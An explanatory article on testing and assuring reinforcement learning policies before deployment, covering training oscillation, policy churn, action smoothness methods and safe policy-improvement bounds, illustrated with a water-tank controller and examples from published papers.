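# Testing and assuring reinforcement learning policies before deployment

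## What a reinforcement learning policy is and what assuring one means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward after each one. The program adjusts itself to increase its total reward over time, without being given the right answer for each situation. The result is a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what a system observes to the action it takes. Companies use such policies to recommend content and to match drivers with passengers, and engineers have used them to control robots and other machines.

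Assuring a policy means gathering enough evidence, before anyone depends on it, that it will behave acceptably where it will operate. Engineers can learn little from reading a neural network policy, because it is a large collection of numbers rather than a list of instructions. Seeing the policy succeed a few times is also weak evidence, because it can fail under different conditions and further training can make it worse.

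### A tank of water

One example is a controller that has to keep a tank of water at 60 °C. The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here is only the temperature. The action is the heater's power, from 0 to 100 percent. The water cools by 1 degree a minute with the heater off, holds steady at half power and warms by 1 degree a minute at full power. After each minute, the controller receives a reward equal to minus the number of degrees between the water's temperature and 60 °C.

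The return is the total reward over time, with later rewards usually discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a one-degree error one minute from now counts nine tenths as much as a one-degree error now.

One possible policy heats at full power below 60 °C, at half power at exactly 60, and not at all above it. Starting from 57 °C, the water reaches 58, then 59, then 60, and stays there. The rewards are −2, −1 and then zeros, so the return is −2 + 0.9 × (−1) = −2.9. Another policy always heats at half power, which keeps the water at 57. The reward is then −3 every minute, so the return is −3 / (1 − 0.9) = −30.

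A value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. Under the full-power policy, the value of 58 °C is −1, and the value of 57 °C is the next reward, −2, plus 0.9 times the value of 58 °C, which gives −2.9. This relation between the value of a state and the value of the one that follows, called the Bellman equation, holds for every state, and many learning algorithms work by making their estimates satisfy it. The equation can also be used to compare actions. At 57 °C, using half power for one minute and then following the full-power policy is worth −3 + 0.9 × (−2.9) = −5.61, so full power, at −2.9, is the better choice. These values are easy to calculate because the state is a single temperature, but when there are hundreds of sensor readings, a neural network has to estimate the values, and errors in its estimates are one reason training goes wrong.

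*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) separates policy evaluation, estimating the expected return of a fixed policy, from policy optimization, finding the best policy. Assurance relies on evaluation, but a policy with a good expected return can still be unsafe. If the tank's rewards are summed over a day without discounting, a policy that always keeps the water at 59 °C scores −1,440. A policy that holds it at exactly 60 °C, except for an hour at 95 °C on one day in a thousand, averages about −2, a much better score, even though it will eventually scald someone.

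### Three meanings of instability

Engineers use the word "instability" for three different problems, and a remedy for one can leave the others untouched.

One problem is that a policy can get worse during training. Suppose an engineer saves five checkpoints (copies of the policy at different moments of training) and measures returns of −20, −6, −3, −11 and −4. The policy got better, then much worse, then partly recovered. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) treats this pattern as a normal feature of reinforcement learning. When training cycles between policies without settling or improving steadily, it is called policy oscillation.

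*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposes two measures of such losses. The first is drawdown, the current return minus the highest return so far. At the fourth checkpoint it is −11 − (−3) = −8. The second is the average of the worst changes in return from one evaluation to the next. This is a conditional value at risk, CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α(X)], where X is the change and VaR_α is the upper limit of the lowest fraction α of outcomes. The changes here are +14, +3, −8 and +7, so with α at one quarter, the worst quarter is the single drop of 8.

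The swings matter for assurance because somebody has to choose which copy to release. According to Echevarrieta and colleagues, common practice is to choose either the last policy or the best of those evaluated during training. In the example, the last policy is not the best, and the third checkpoint may not be either, because each return is estimated from a limited number of runs and nobody measured the policies in between. Monotonic improvement, meaning that no update lowers the expected return, would remove this difficulty, but the known guarantees of it require strong assumptions.

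Action oscillation is a fault of a single, fixed policy. If the tank's controller acts every second and its thermometer jitters between 59.9 and 60.1, the policy above switches the heater between full power and off, perhaps every second. The water stays within a few hundredths of a degree of 60, so the return is almost perfect while the switch wears out. The reward contains no term for wear, so measuring the return will not reveal the problem.

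Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, trace the fault to policies that respond too strongly to small changes of state. A Lipschitz constant expresses that sensitivity as a number K such that the distance between two actions is never more than K times the distance between the states that led to them. The tank policy jumps 100 percentage points over 0.2 of a degree, so its K is at least 500 points per degree. A policy with a K of 50 would change its action by at most 10 points over the same 0.2 of a degree. Other measures use only the actions. For example, the "action oscillation ratio" in *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia* (2021) rises as a policy picks different actions in consecutive steps.

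The remaining problem is regression between versions, in which a new policy fails where the old one succeeded, even if it is better on average. Many deployed policies are frozen, meaning that their parameters no longer change after approval. Conditions still change, for example when limescale builds up on the tank's heater, and at some point the operator retrains the policy and replaces the old one. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) call this routine "train-then-fix" in *Position*.

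Research on other kinds of machine learning has a measure for this. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), a paper on language models, defines a negative flip as a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct cases that the new one gets wrong. Suppose the old tank policy passes 90 of 100 test situations and the new one passes 95, but the new one fails 4 of the 90 that the old one passed. The pass rate rises by 5 points, and the negative flip rate is 4/90, or 4.4 percent. If the four cases are all cold mornings, people who shower early have a worse system than before. The measure needs some care when applied to a policy, because a run contains chance events, and a single pass followed by a failure may be luck.

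*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) describes a more serious form, in which an update meant to improve performance weakens safety properties that the policy had on earlier tasks. Freezing a policy prevents this only until the next update. Freezing also does nothing for action oscillation, since a policy that rapidly switches a heater on and off will keep doing so after it is frozen.

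### The vocabulary of assurance

A hazard is a state or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm. For the tank, water above 70 °C at the outlet is a hazard because it can scald someone. Engineers look for hazards before they write requirements. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) work through an example with a simulated delivery vehicle. A HAZOP, a structured review of how a system might depart from its intended behaviour, showed that about 20 time steps spent in unsafe zones could put the cargo at substantial risk. The resulting requirement was that the vehicle spend no more than 20 time steps in such a zone.

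The operating domain is the conditions that the system is meant to work in and was assessed for. For the tank, these might include inflow between 5 and 20 °C, a maximum rate at which people draw hot water, and a working thermometer. Evidence gathered within those limits doesn't support claims about a tank whose thermometer has failed. In its account of AI assurance, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, likewise asks for evidence that a system does its job safely and reliably within its declared operational domain.

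Verification checks whether a system meets its stated requirements. Validation checks whether a system that meets them would serve its purpose in real use. A policy controlling a hot-water tank could satisfy "never above 70 °C" by keeping the water lukewarm, where Legionella bacteria grow. Verification against that requirement alone would find nothing wrong, but validation should reveal the problem. Authors use "verification" more or less broadly. Imrie and colleagues use it for an evaluation that an independent team plans and carries out. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, use it for mathematical analysis of a trained policy. Some of these analyses give certainty, and are more plainly called proofs, while others give only a probability.

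Certification is a formal decision, usually by a regulator or other authorized body, that a system meets the applicable rules. It applies to a release candidate, which is a specific version submitted for approval, so it may not cover the policy that results from retraining.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The definition in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) ties the claim to "a given application in a given operating environment". Test reports alone are not a safety case, because someone still has to explain why those tests, run on that version of the system, justify a claim about the conditions in which people will use it.

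### Why a policy is harder to test than an image classifier

A test case for a policy may be a state from which the policy must act, as *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it, but the policy's actions then determine which states come next. Engineers call this a closed loop. A policy therefore has no fixed test set like the photographs used to test an image classifier. The classifier's answer to one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next, so its error rate on a large, representative set is a fair forecast of its error rate in use.

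Small errors can grow in a closed loop. Suppose the thermometer lags and the tank's policy overcorrects, so that water 1 degree too cold ends up 1.1 degrees too hot, then 1.21 too cold, and so on. After 25 swings the error is about 10.8 degrees and the water is above 70 °C. With a second policy, whose corrections are about a tenth weaker, each error is nine tenths the size of the one before, and after 25 swings the water is within a tenth of a degree of the target. An examiner who compared the two policies one decision at a time would see little difference. More generally, Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be robust at every single step and still violate a safety requirement over a long run.

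Rare mistakes also become more likely to occur at least once over a long run. A controller that decides once a minute makes 1,440 decisions a day. If each carried an independent 0.1 percent chance of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one in a day would be 1 − 0.999¹⁴⁴⁰, or about 76 percent. But feedback can let a controller correct its mistakes. If it heats too little for one minute, it can measure the result and heat more in the next, which a classifier cannot do with a photograph it has already labelled. The error rate of single decisions may therefore make a policy look either safer or more dangerous than it is. For this reason, Imrie and colleagues recommend judging sequences of steps rather than individual pairs of state and action.

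The same distinction applies to proof. A step-wise property concerns one decision, for example that the heater must be off for every thermometer reading between 69 and 71 °C. A multi-step property concerns everything that can follow, for example that for every starting state s₀ in an agreed set and every later time t, the state sₜ must not be unsafe. Proving a step-wise property requires only the policy, while proving a multi-step property also requires a description of how the tank responds. If that description is wrong, the proof may not hold for the real tank.

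Records collected under one policy are of limited use for estimating how another would perform, a task called off-policy evaluation. If the old controller kept the water between 58 and 62 °C, its records don't show what the new one would do to a tank at 68 °C. In some applications, the policy also changes its environment. Behdin and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system that changes its users' preferences by repeatedly suggesting certain content, so even an accurate record of last year's users doesn't describe the users a new policy will serve.

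### Five sources of confidence

Engineers and researchers draw confidence in a policy from five sources. Safe learning steps restrict each update in training or retraining so that the new policy is no worse, or no less safe, than the one before. Testing measures how often and how badly the finished policy fails, either by running it in a simulator or in trials, or by estimating its performance from records. Proof shows mathematically that a stated property holds for every case in a defined set, including cases nobody tried. Limits in operation block or replace unsafe actions while the system runs, or hand control to a simpler, trusted fallback controller when the learned policy is not trusted. A safety case is a structured argument for why the evidence as a whole supports releasing the policy.

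Developers often combine these sources. Anisimov and colleagues use proof to mark out a region of network parameters in which every policy meets a safety requirement, then pull each training update back into that region. A safety case can cite the other four sources as evidence.

Researchers disagree about which methods assurance must rely on. Marzari and colleagues hold that testing alone cannot rule out rare failures. Imrie and colleagues argue that safety constraints during learning do not provide systematic assurance across a system's life. Anisimov and colleagues warn that a mechanism which overrides unsafe actions may hide that the underlying policy no longer behaves safely.

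The last dispute could arise over a cut-out switch that turns the tank's heater off at 70 °C. One engineer may argue that the switch makes the policy's mistakes much less important. Another may reply that a policy that trips the switch every day is not fit for release, and that the switch does nothing about water that is too cold.

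## Why policies oscillate or get worse, and how that causes harm

Many reinforcement learning algorithms build on policy iteration, which alternates between two steps. The evaluation step calculates the value of every state under the current policy. The improvement step then changes the policy to take, in each state, the action with the highest sum of next reward and discounted value of the next state. For example, the tank policy that always heats at half power has a value of −30 at 57 °C and, by the same calculation, −20 at 58 °C. From 57 °C, half power for the next minute is worth −3 + 0.9 × (−30) = −30, while full power is worth −2 + 0.9 × (−20) = −20, so the improvement step switches to full power.

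With exact values, this procedure never makes a policy worse in any state. It also reaches an optimal policy after a finite number of rounds if there are finitely many possible policies (Bertsekas, 2011, *Approximate policy iteration*).

Problems arise when there are too many states to store a value for each. The algorithm then estimates values using a formula or neural network with far fewer parameters (adjustable numbers) than there are states. Because states share parameters, correcting the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others. The data come mostly from states that the current policy visits, but the improvement step also relies on estimates for states the policy avoids, and those can be badly wrong.

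### How two policies can each make the other look better

Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, show the problem with a five-state example. The program starts in state A and makes one choice, to go left through B and then D or right through C and then E. There is no discounting. In the first version of the example, the true values are 0 for B, 1 for D, 2 for C and 3 for E, so going right is better, with a return of 2 rather than 0. However, the estimator stores a single value for B and E, and another for C and D.

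Suppose the policy goes left, visiting B and D. The evaluation step fits their values exactly, at 0 and 1. Because of the sharing, C also gets 1. The improvement step compares B at 0 with C at 1 and switches to going right. The policy now visits C and E, and the evaluation step fits their values at 2 and 3, which gives B a value of 3. The improvement step compares B at 3 with C at 2 and switches back to going left, and the cycle repeats forever.

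Young and Sutton produce two other failures by changing only the order of the rewards along each path, so going right still returns 2 and going left still returns 0.

| True values of B, D, C, E | Estimates while going left | Estimates while going right | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | B 0, C 1: switch to right | B 3, C 2: switch to left | Never settles |
| 0, −1, 2, −1 | B 0, C −1: stay left | B −1, C 2: stay right | Depends on the starting policy |
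| 0, −1, 2, 3 | B 0, C −1: stay left | B 3, C 2: switch to left | Always ends on left |

Young and Sutton consider the last version the most problematic. Training settles, so nothing looks unstable, but it settles on the worse policy even if it starts from the better one. In all three versions, the estimates are exactly right for every state the current policy visits, so an engineer who checked only those states would measure zero error.

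The same failures appear in algorithms that change the policy more gradually. Young and Sutton ran three of them 30 times on each version. They used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, and two actor-critic methods, which adjust a policy in small steps using a separate value estimate. On the first version, Q-learning oscillated, while the actor-critic methods settled on choosing between left and right at random. On the last version, all three consistently ended with the inferior policy.

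The results with a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network, were less clear-cut. A network with four hidden units learned to perform well on every version. With two hidden units, it oscillated on the first version. On the last version, 7 of 30 runs oscillated and the others ended with the inferior policy. A larger network solved this toy problem, but Young and Sutton expect that the worlds these programs act in will often be much larger than any network can represent.

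Monte Carlo policy gradient is one method that avoids the problem. It adjusts the policy directly, in whatever direction raises the measured return, without relying on a value estimate. It can still get stuck at a local optimum, but it has no tendency to leave the best policy it can represent. However, measured returns are noisy, which is a major reason engineers use value estimates.

### Greedy regions and chattering

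Bertsekas explains oscillation geometrically. Every setting of the estimator's parameters is a point in a space, and at each point some policy looks best. The points where a given policy looks best form its greedy region. Each policy also has a target, the point that the evaluation step produces for it. If a policy's target lies in its own greedy region, training can settle there. If the target lies in another policy's region, the improvement step switches to that policy. Since there are finitely many policies and each one determines the next, training that does not settle must eventually repeat a cycle of policies.

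His example needs only one parameter, w. It uses costs, but it works the same way with rewards. In state 1, the program can stay, which earns 1 and almost always leaves it in state 1, or move to state 2, which earns nothing. State 2 leads back to state 1 and also earns nothing. The estimator values state 1 at w and state 2 at 2w. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying is the best policy and is worth about 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so its target is close to w = 10. But at w = 10 the estimator values state 2 at 20, when its true value is about 9, so moving looks better. A policy that always moves earns nothing, so its target is w = 0. At w = 0 the estimator values both states at 0, so the immediate reward of 1 makes staying look better again. The two greedy regions meet at w ≈ 1.11, where staying and moving look equally good (1 + 0.9w = 0.9 × 2w).

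Most algorithms move the parameters towards the target in small steps instead of jumping to it. When w is below 1.11 it rises towards 10, and when it is above 1.11 it falls towards 0, so it hovers around the boundary. If the steps shrink over time, w converges to 1.11 while the policy keeps switching, which is called chattering. A parameter that has stopped moving is therefore no evidence that the policy has settled, and 1.11 is not the value of state 1 under either policy. *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration* (Gopalan and Thoppe, 2022) later gave a mathematical account of this behaviour for Q-learning and a related algorithm, in which the oscillation corresponds to a "sliding mode" along such a boundary.

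Bertsekas attributes the cycles partly to the fit giving more weight to states that the current policy visits, so the weights change whenever the policy does. He proves that policy iteration cannot cycle if engineers sort states into groups and fix the weights within each group in advance. Young and Sutton's estimator also groups states, but its weights follow the current policy, so it can still oscillate. Fixing the weights limits which kinds of estimator engineers can use and does not ensure a good result. In the last version of the five-state problem, for example, averaging with equal weights would value B and E at 1.5 and C and D at 0.5, and training would still settle on going left.

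### What the error bound guarantees

A classical result limits how bad the policies can become. Let α be the discount factor (γ in the tank example), and let δ be the largest error that the evaluation step makes in any state. In the long run, the gap between the value of the current policy and the best possible value, in any state, is at most

2δα / (1 − α)²

For α = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 2 × 0.1 × 0.99 / 0.01² = 1,980. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so even the worst policy is within 100 of the best, and a bound of 1,980 rules out no policy.

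The bound is much smaller if training settles on one policy. Bertsekas (2010), in *Pathologies of Temporal Difference Methods in Approximate Dynamic Programming*, shows that the gap is then at most 2δα / (1 − α), or 19.8 with the same numbers, which is still a fifth of the range of returns. Roughly, errors of δ can make an action look better than it is by up to 2δα, and a policy that loses that amount at every step loses 2δα / (1 − α) in total. The earlier bound is larger by a factor of 1 / (1 − α), which is 100 here, because it also covers training that never settles.

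Bertsekas adds that the larger bound is tight in theory, meaning that some problem attains it, but that experiments usually turn out much better. The bound is therefore usually too loose to be useful for assurance, and a bigger problem is that engineers seldom know δ. Chandrashekar and Bhatnagar (2018), in *Approximate dynamic programming with (min, +) linear function approximation*, point out that the bound requires a limit on the worst error in any state, while the usual least-squares fitting controls only a weighted average of errors. In the first version of the five-state problem, when the policy goes right, the average error over visited states is 0, but the estimate for B is 3 and its true value is 0, so δ is at least 3.

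### Overshooting and the Tetris scores

In *A reinterpretation of the policy oscillation phenomenon in approximate policy iteration*, Wagner describes oscillation as repeated overshooting. One of his examples has two decision points that look identical to the policy, and the only reward comes from going left at the first and right at the second. A policy that always goes left, or always goes right, gets no reward. A policy that goes left with probability q succeeds with probability q(1 − q), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 at q = 1/2. Small adjustments to q can settle at 1/2, but an improvement step that always switches fully to the action that looks best can only jump between q = 0 and q = 1, passing over 1/2 each time.

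Wagner makes this precise by comparing policy iteration with natural policy gradient, a method that moves the policy in the direction of improvement by a chosen step size. He extends an earlier proof for a single update to show that a whole sequence of full switches is the limit of natural gradient updates as the step size grows towards infinity. On this view, oscillation can come from steps that are too long, which is one reason for conservative updates. This fits Young and Sutton's finding that actor-critic methods settled on a random mixture in the problem where Q-learning oscillated.

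It is less certain whether oscillation explains poor results in practice. The best-known case is the video game Tetris. Bertsekas (2010) reports that policy iteration with a standard set of 22 features of the board averaged a few thousand points. A random search over the weights of the same features averaged 600,000 to 900,000, so the features could clearly support good play. He argued that oscillation between poor policies was seriously hampering policy iteration, but he left the cause open in his 2011 survey.

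Wagner tested the explanation by running several algorithms on Tetris with those features. When he softened the improvement step, so that the policy sometimes took actions other than the best-looking one, he could avoid the collapse in scores that others had attributed to oscillation. Scores still stalled far below those of random search, and his best result, about 50,000 points, did not last. He did see signs of oscillation, but with suitable settings it was mostly brief. All the algorithms were numerically unstable. In one common set-up, the matrices in their calculations typically had condition numbers above 10⁹, so a relative error of one part in a billion in the input could produce an error as large as the answer.

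This evidence is a correlation, and Wagner presents numerical instability as the likelier explanation without claiming to have proved it. But gradient methods, which take smaller steps, also did badly at Tetris, so oscillation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The dispute matters to anyone repairing a training run because smaller steps may stop a policy from overshooting but won't fix an ill-conditioned calculation. The score falls in the same way in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which problem is present.

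### Policy churn in deep networks

A deep network's policy changes far faster during training than practitioners expect. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied two agents based on Q-learning, DoubleDQN and R2D2, on 15 Atari video games. They found that a single training update changed which action had the highest estimated value in about 9 percent of states for DoubleDQN and 6 percent for R2D2, measured on states from the agent's past experience. They also asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the action in 10 percent of states. The median answer was 1,000, but the measured figure was about one.

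If each update changes the preferred action in 10 percent of states, the preferred action in an average state changes a million times over a typical run of 10 million updates. Much of this change is unrelated to improvement. In the game Pong, about 5 percent of actions still changed with each update after the score had stopped rising.

Schaul and colleagues tested possible causes of churn by removing them one at a time. Churn stayed high when they trained on a fixed set of data, and when they replaced the network's moving learning targets with measured returns. Switching between equivalent actions did not account for most of it either. Churn fell sharply when they replaced deep learning with a linear estimator. They conclude that churn requires both noisy updates and a network in which each update can affect every state. Small differences between the values of actions also contribute, because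 a slight error can then change which action looks best.

The researchers doubt that this churn is the policy oscillation Bertsekas describes, which arises because the estimator cannot represent the values accurately. The networks in these experiments should have had enough capacity, and larger networks churned more. Churn can also be useful. DoubleDQN often learned well without deliberately random actions, because its constantly changing policy tried enough different things. When the researchers removed the random actions and also reduced the churn in the agent's behaviour, performance collapsed in most games.

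An agent can change so many actions without losing points because many choices in these games make no difference, such as which direction to press while falling. But if a system's reward leaves out some kinds of harm, changed actions could cause that harm without lowering the return. Two neighbouring checkpoints can have the same return and act differently in nearly a tenth of states. These measurements come from value-based agents playing games, though Schaul and colleagues mention a preliminary result that hints at high churn in some actor-critic agents too.

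Another problem is loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually loses its ability to learn from new data. The risk for an operator who keeps retraining one network is that it will eventually fail to adapt when conditions change. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) offers a theory of how plasticity is lost in deep reinforcement learning and proposes a remedy, Sample Weight Decay, that engineers can add to different algorithms. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) write that earlier work had found many measures that correlate with loss of plasticity without clearly identifying its cause. They study the problem in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that often controls robots by drawing each action from a bell curve. They link the loss to the width of that curve,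 which determines how widely the policy explores, and their tests include a real robotic arm with seven joints.

### From unstable training to a bad release

Unstable training harms users only if someone releases the policy it produced. When training cycles, the policy developers get depends on when they stop. In the first version of the five-state problem, stopping one update later can mean a return of 0 instead of 2. Training for longer does not reliably help. On the last version, Young and Sutton saw Q-learning move towards the better policy at first and then drop suddenly to the worse one.

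Bertsekas concludes that after a training run that may have chattered, developers have to simulate the many policies it generated and pick the most promising. He warns that this work may cancel the speed advantage of updating in small steps. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also introduces bias. Because of churn, the test results for one checkpoint are weak evidence about the next.

Retraining can also remove a skill the old version had, because a good policy's records contain few dangerous states. If the operator retrains the tank's policy on a year of data recorded between 58 and 62 °C, each update can still change what the network does at 40 °C, but almost nothing in the data will correct a mistake there. The fault appears only after a power cut, when the water is cold and the new policy handles it worse than the old one did.

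Two experiments show that starting from a good policy does little to stop training from making it worse. Gopalan and Thoppe ran a variant of DQN three times on a problem with two states and two actions. Their estimator could represent the best values perfectly, and every run started from the same parameters, with behaviour close to the best policy. One run converged to the best policy, another settled on a worse one, and the third oscillated between two worse ones. Schaul and colleagues discuss earlier work in which researchers copied a high-performing policy and kept training the copy on data generated by the original. The copy became unstable and sometimes collapsed. Schaul and colleagues suggest that churn is part of the reason, because the copy kept changing but never got to act on those changes and learn from the results.

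### Rapid switching by a fixed policy

Action oscillation can cause damage after training has ended. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout et al., 2020) describes a drone controller from earlier research that followed the pilot's commands decently in simulation. On the real drone, rapid changes in the controller's motor commands could overheat the motors or even make the drone impossible to fly. *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia* shows simulated cars that keep switching between changing lanes and adjusting speed when neither is needed.

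Policies can learn to oscillate even on a very simple task. Mysore and colleagues trained policies to follow a moving target along a line, with no noise and no complicated physics. The ideal action was to move by the remaining distance. The policies instead learned something close to on-off control, pushing hard one way and then the other. This behaviour appeared early in training, and further training did not seem to correct it.

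To reduce switching, engineers first have to measure it. When a policy chooses from a short list of actions, they can use the action oscillation ratio, which is 0.3 for a car that changes its action 30 times in 100 steps. For continuous commands such as motor power, Mysore and colleagues break the signal down into its frequencies and calculate

Sm = (2 / (n·f_s)) × (M₁f₁ + M₂f₂ + … + Mₙfₙ)

where Mᵢ is the strength of the signal at frequency fᵢ, n is the number of frequencies and f_s is the number of samples per second. A 40 Hz vibration adds 20 times as much to the score as a 2 Hz movement of the same strength. Lower scores mean smoother control, but a score for one task says little about a score for another.

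An obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the action changes. In the policy inertia experiments, a penalty of 0.05 per change reduced switching in a simulated overtaking task but backfired at a simulated intersection, where rewards are rare and the researchers suspect the penalty distorted what the policy learned. Another option is to filter the commands the policy chooses, but Mysore and colleagues found that filters behaved inconsistently when used with neural network controllers.

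In policy inertia, a second learned function outputs a probability μ for the current situation. The system repeats its last action with probability μ and otherwise follows the ordinary policy. Suppose a car has just accelerated, and the ordinary policy would now change lanes with probability 0.6 and accelerate with probability 0.4. With μ = 0.5, the chance of accelerating again is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Training adjusts μ to increase the return, so the system can repeat an action when switching is pointless and change it when necessary.

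The researchers prove that some choice of μ always gives no more switching and no lower return than the ordinary policy. This guarantee is weak, because setting μ = 0 everywhere satisfies it without changing the policy. The experiments are better evidence for the method, which switched actions less than two standard algorithms, DQN and soft actor-critic, on four driving tasks and four Atari games while earning similar returns. When the researchers forced μ to stay above a high minimum, switching fell further, but the return also fell.

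Mysore and colleagues' method, Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), adds two penalties to the training objective. If J is the usual objective, CAPS maximizes

J − λ_T·L_T − λ_S·L_S

L_T is the distance between the policy's actions in one state and in the next, and L_S is the distance between its actions in a state and in a random nearby state. The weights λ_T and λ_S set how much each penalty counts. In effect, the penalties lower the policy's Lipschitz constant around the states sampled in training. They do not cap it, so the policy's actions can still change sharply around states that training rarely reached.

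On a simulated pendulum, CAPS cut the smoothness score of one algorithm, DDPG, from 47.6 to 7.1 (in thousandths, where lower is smoother), averaged over 11 training runs, but the average return fell from −146 to −188. Mysore and colleagues attribute such losses to policies moving more gently and so taking longer to reach their goal. On a simulated four-legged robot, however, PPO's score improved from 6.1 to 1.6 and its average return rose, though returns varied a lot between runs. On the real drone, CAPS reduced power consumption by almost 80 percent compared with the earlier controller.

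Researchers disagree about which penalty matters. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) keeps the penalty on consecutive actions and drops the one on nearby states, because the CAPS experiments showed that the first did more for smoothness. Mysore and colleagues had expected the penalty on consecutive actions to be enough where the simulator is accurate. They included the penalty on nearby states to help policies cope with sensor noise and differences between simulation and reality, so a comparison only in simulation could undervalue it.

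Researchers also disagree about whether randomness makes switching worse. The policy inertia researchers expect it to, because algorithms such as soft actor-critic reward a policy for varying its actions. But Mysore and colleagues found that soft actor-critic and PPO learned relatively smooth policies even without CAPS. On the pendulum, soft actor-critic scored 9.3 and DDPG scored 47.6, where lower is smoother. They may disagree because the policy inertia researchers studied choices between separate manoeuvres, while Mysore and colleagues studied continuous commands, where a small random variation changes the action only slightly.

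The loss of responsiveness matters most when something goes wrong. A smooth tank policy reduces wear on the heater's switch, but if the water is heading for 70 °C, the heater should go from full power to off at once. A smoothness penalty discourages that jump as well as pointless ones, and if overheating was rare in training, a slow reaction to it will barely affect the average return. Engineers who smooth a policy therefore need to test how fast it reacts to emergencies as well as how much less it switches.

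## The view that every update must be shown not to make things worse

One answer to unstable training is to refuse any change that might lower performance. The operator starts from a baseline, the trusted policy or controller already in use, and replaces it only on good evidence that the new policy's expected return is at least as high. The new policy then becomes the baseline for the next change. If the evidence is sound each time, the tenth policy in use is at least as good as the first, and oscillation during training may waste computing time but cannot affect users or a plant.

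The case for this requirement is strongest where a bad update is hard to notice or undo. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) points out that many learned policies will run on large numbers of separate devices that nobody can patch quickly. A policy for managing crops may take years to show results. *Cautious Policy Programming* (Zhu, Kitamura and Matsubara, 2021) considers the lack of guaranteed improvement a crucial reason why reinforcement learning has mostly stayed in games and laboratory robotics. The requirement also spares engineers from defining acceptable behaviour in every situation, since they only have to compare the new policy with one that people already accept.

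Engineers can apply the test to every update during training, or only to the version they are about to release. A policy that keeps learning on the real tank needs every update tested, because each one immediately controls the heater. If training takes place in a simulator, a bad update harms nobody, so testing only the release version is enough.

### Mixing a little of the new policy into the old

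Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether any measure of performance is certain to improve at every step of learning. Policy iteration with estimated values offers none. Their alternative, conservative policy iteration, moves only part of the way towards the actions that look best:

π_new(a|s) = (1 − α)·π(a|s) + α·π′(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s, π′ is the policy proposed by the improvement step, and α is the share of decisions that follow π′, so α = 0.01 means one decision in a hundred. In Wagner's example with two identical-looking decision points, switching fully to the proposed policy got no reward, but a policy that starts from always going left and moves with α = 0.1 succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

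The size of a safe α depends on how good the proposal is. The advantage of an action is its value minus the value of following the current policy. For the tank at 57 °C, half power was worth −5.61 and the full-power policy −2.9, so half power had an advantage of −2.71. The policy advantage, A, is the average advantage of the proposal's actions over the states that the current policy visits. Engineers can therefore estimate it before running the proposal. Kakade and Langford prove that

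improvement ≥ (α / (1 − γ)) × (A − 2αγε / (1 − γ(1 − α)))

where ε is the size of the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that the proposal has in any single state.

For small α, the gain grows in proportion to α, while the subtracted penalty grows with α². The mixed policy first departs from the current one in a state that the current policy visits, so A accounts for that departure correctly. Errors come only from later departures, and the chance of two departures is proportional to α². If A is positive, a small enough α therefore always gives an improvement.

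Kakade and Langford scale returns to lie between 0 and the largest possible reward, R. Choosing α = (1 − γ)A / 4R guarantees an improvement of at least A² / 8R. With R = 1, A = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, α is 0.00025, so the system follows the proposal once in 4,000 decisions and the guaranteed improvement is 0.00125. At that rate, going from the worst possible return to the best could take 800 updates, even if every update found a proposal with the same advantage.

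The method also needs a restart distribution, so engineers must be able to start the system in states they choose. This is easy in a simulator but often impossible in a plant. The guarantee then covers the return averaged over those states, and Kakade and Langford warn that a policy chosen for that average may do poorly from the states where the system normally starts.

### The trust-region bound and its price

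Mixtures are awkward to use, since after 100 updates the policy is a blend of 101 policies. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the guarantee to any policy that chooses its actions with probabilities, including a neural network. In place of α they used the KL divergence, a measure of how differently two policies spread probability over actions, which is 0 when they are identical. Their bound is

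η(new) ≥ L(new) − C × D_max, with C = 4εγ / (1 − γ)²

Here η is the expected return, D_max is the largest KL divergence in any state, and ε is the largest advantage, in absolute value, of any action in any state. L estimates the new policy's return from the advantages of its actions, assuming that it visits the same states as the old policy. If the policy does not change, the right-hand side equals the current return. An algorithm that maximizes the right-hand side at every update can therefore never lower the return.

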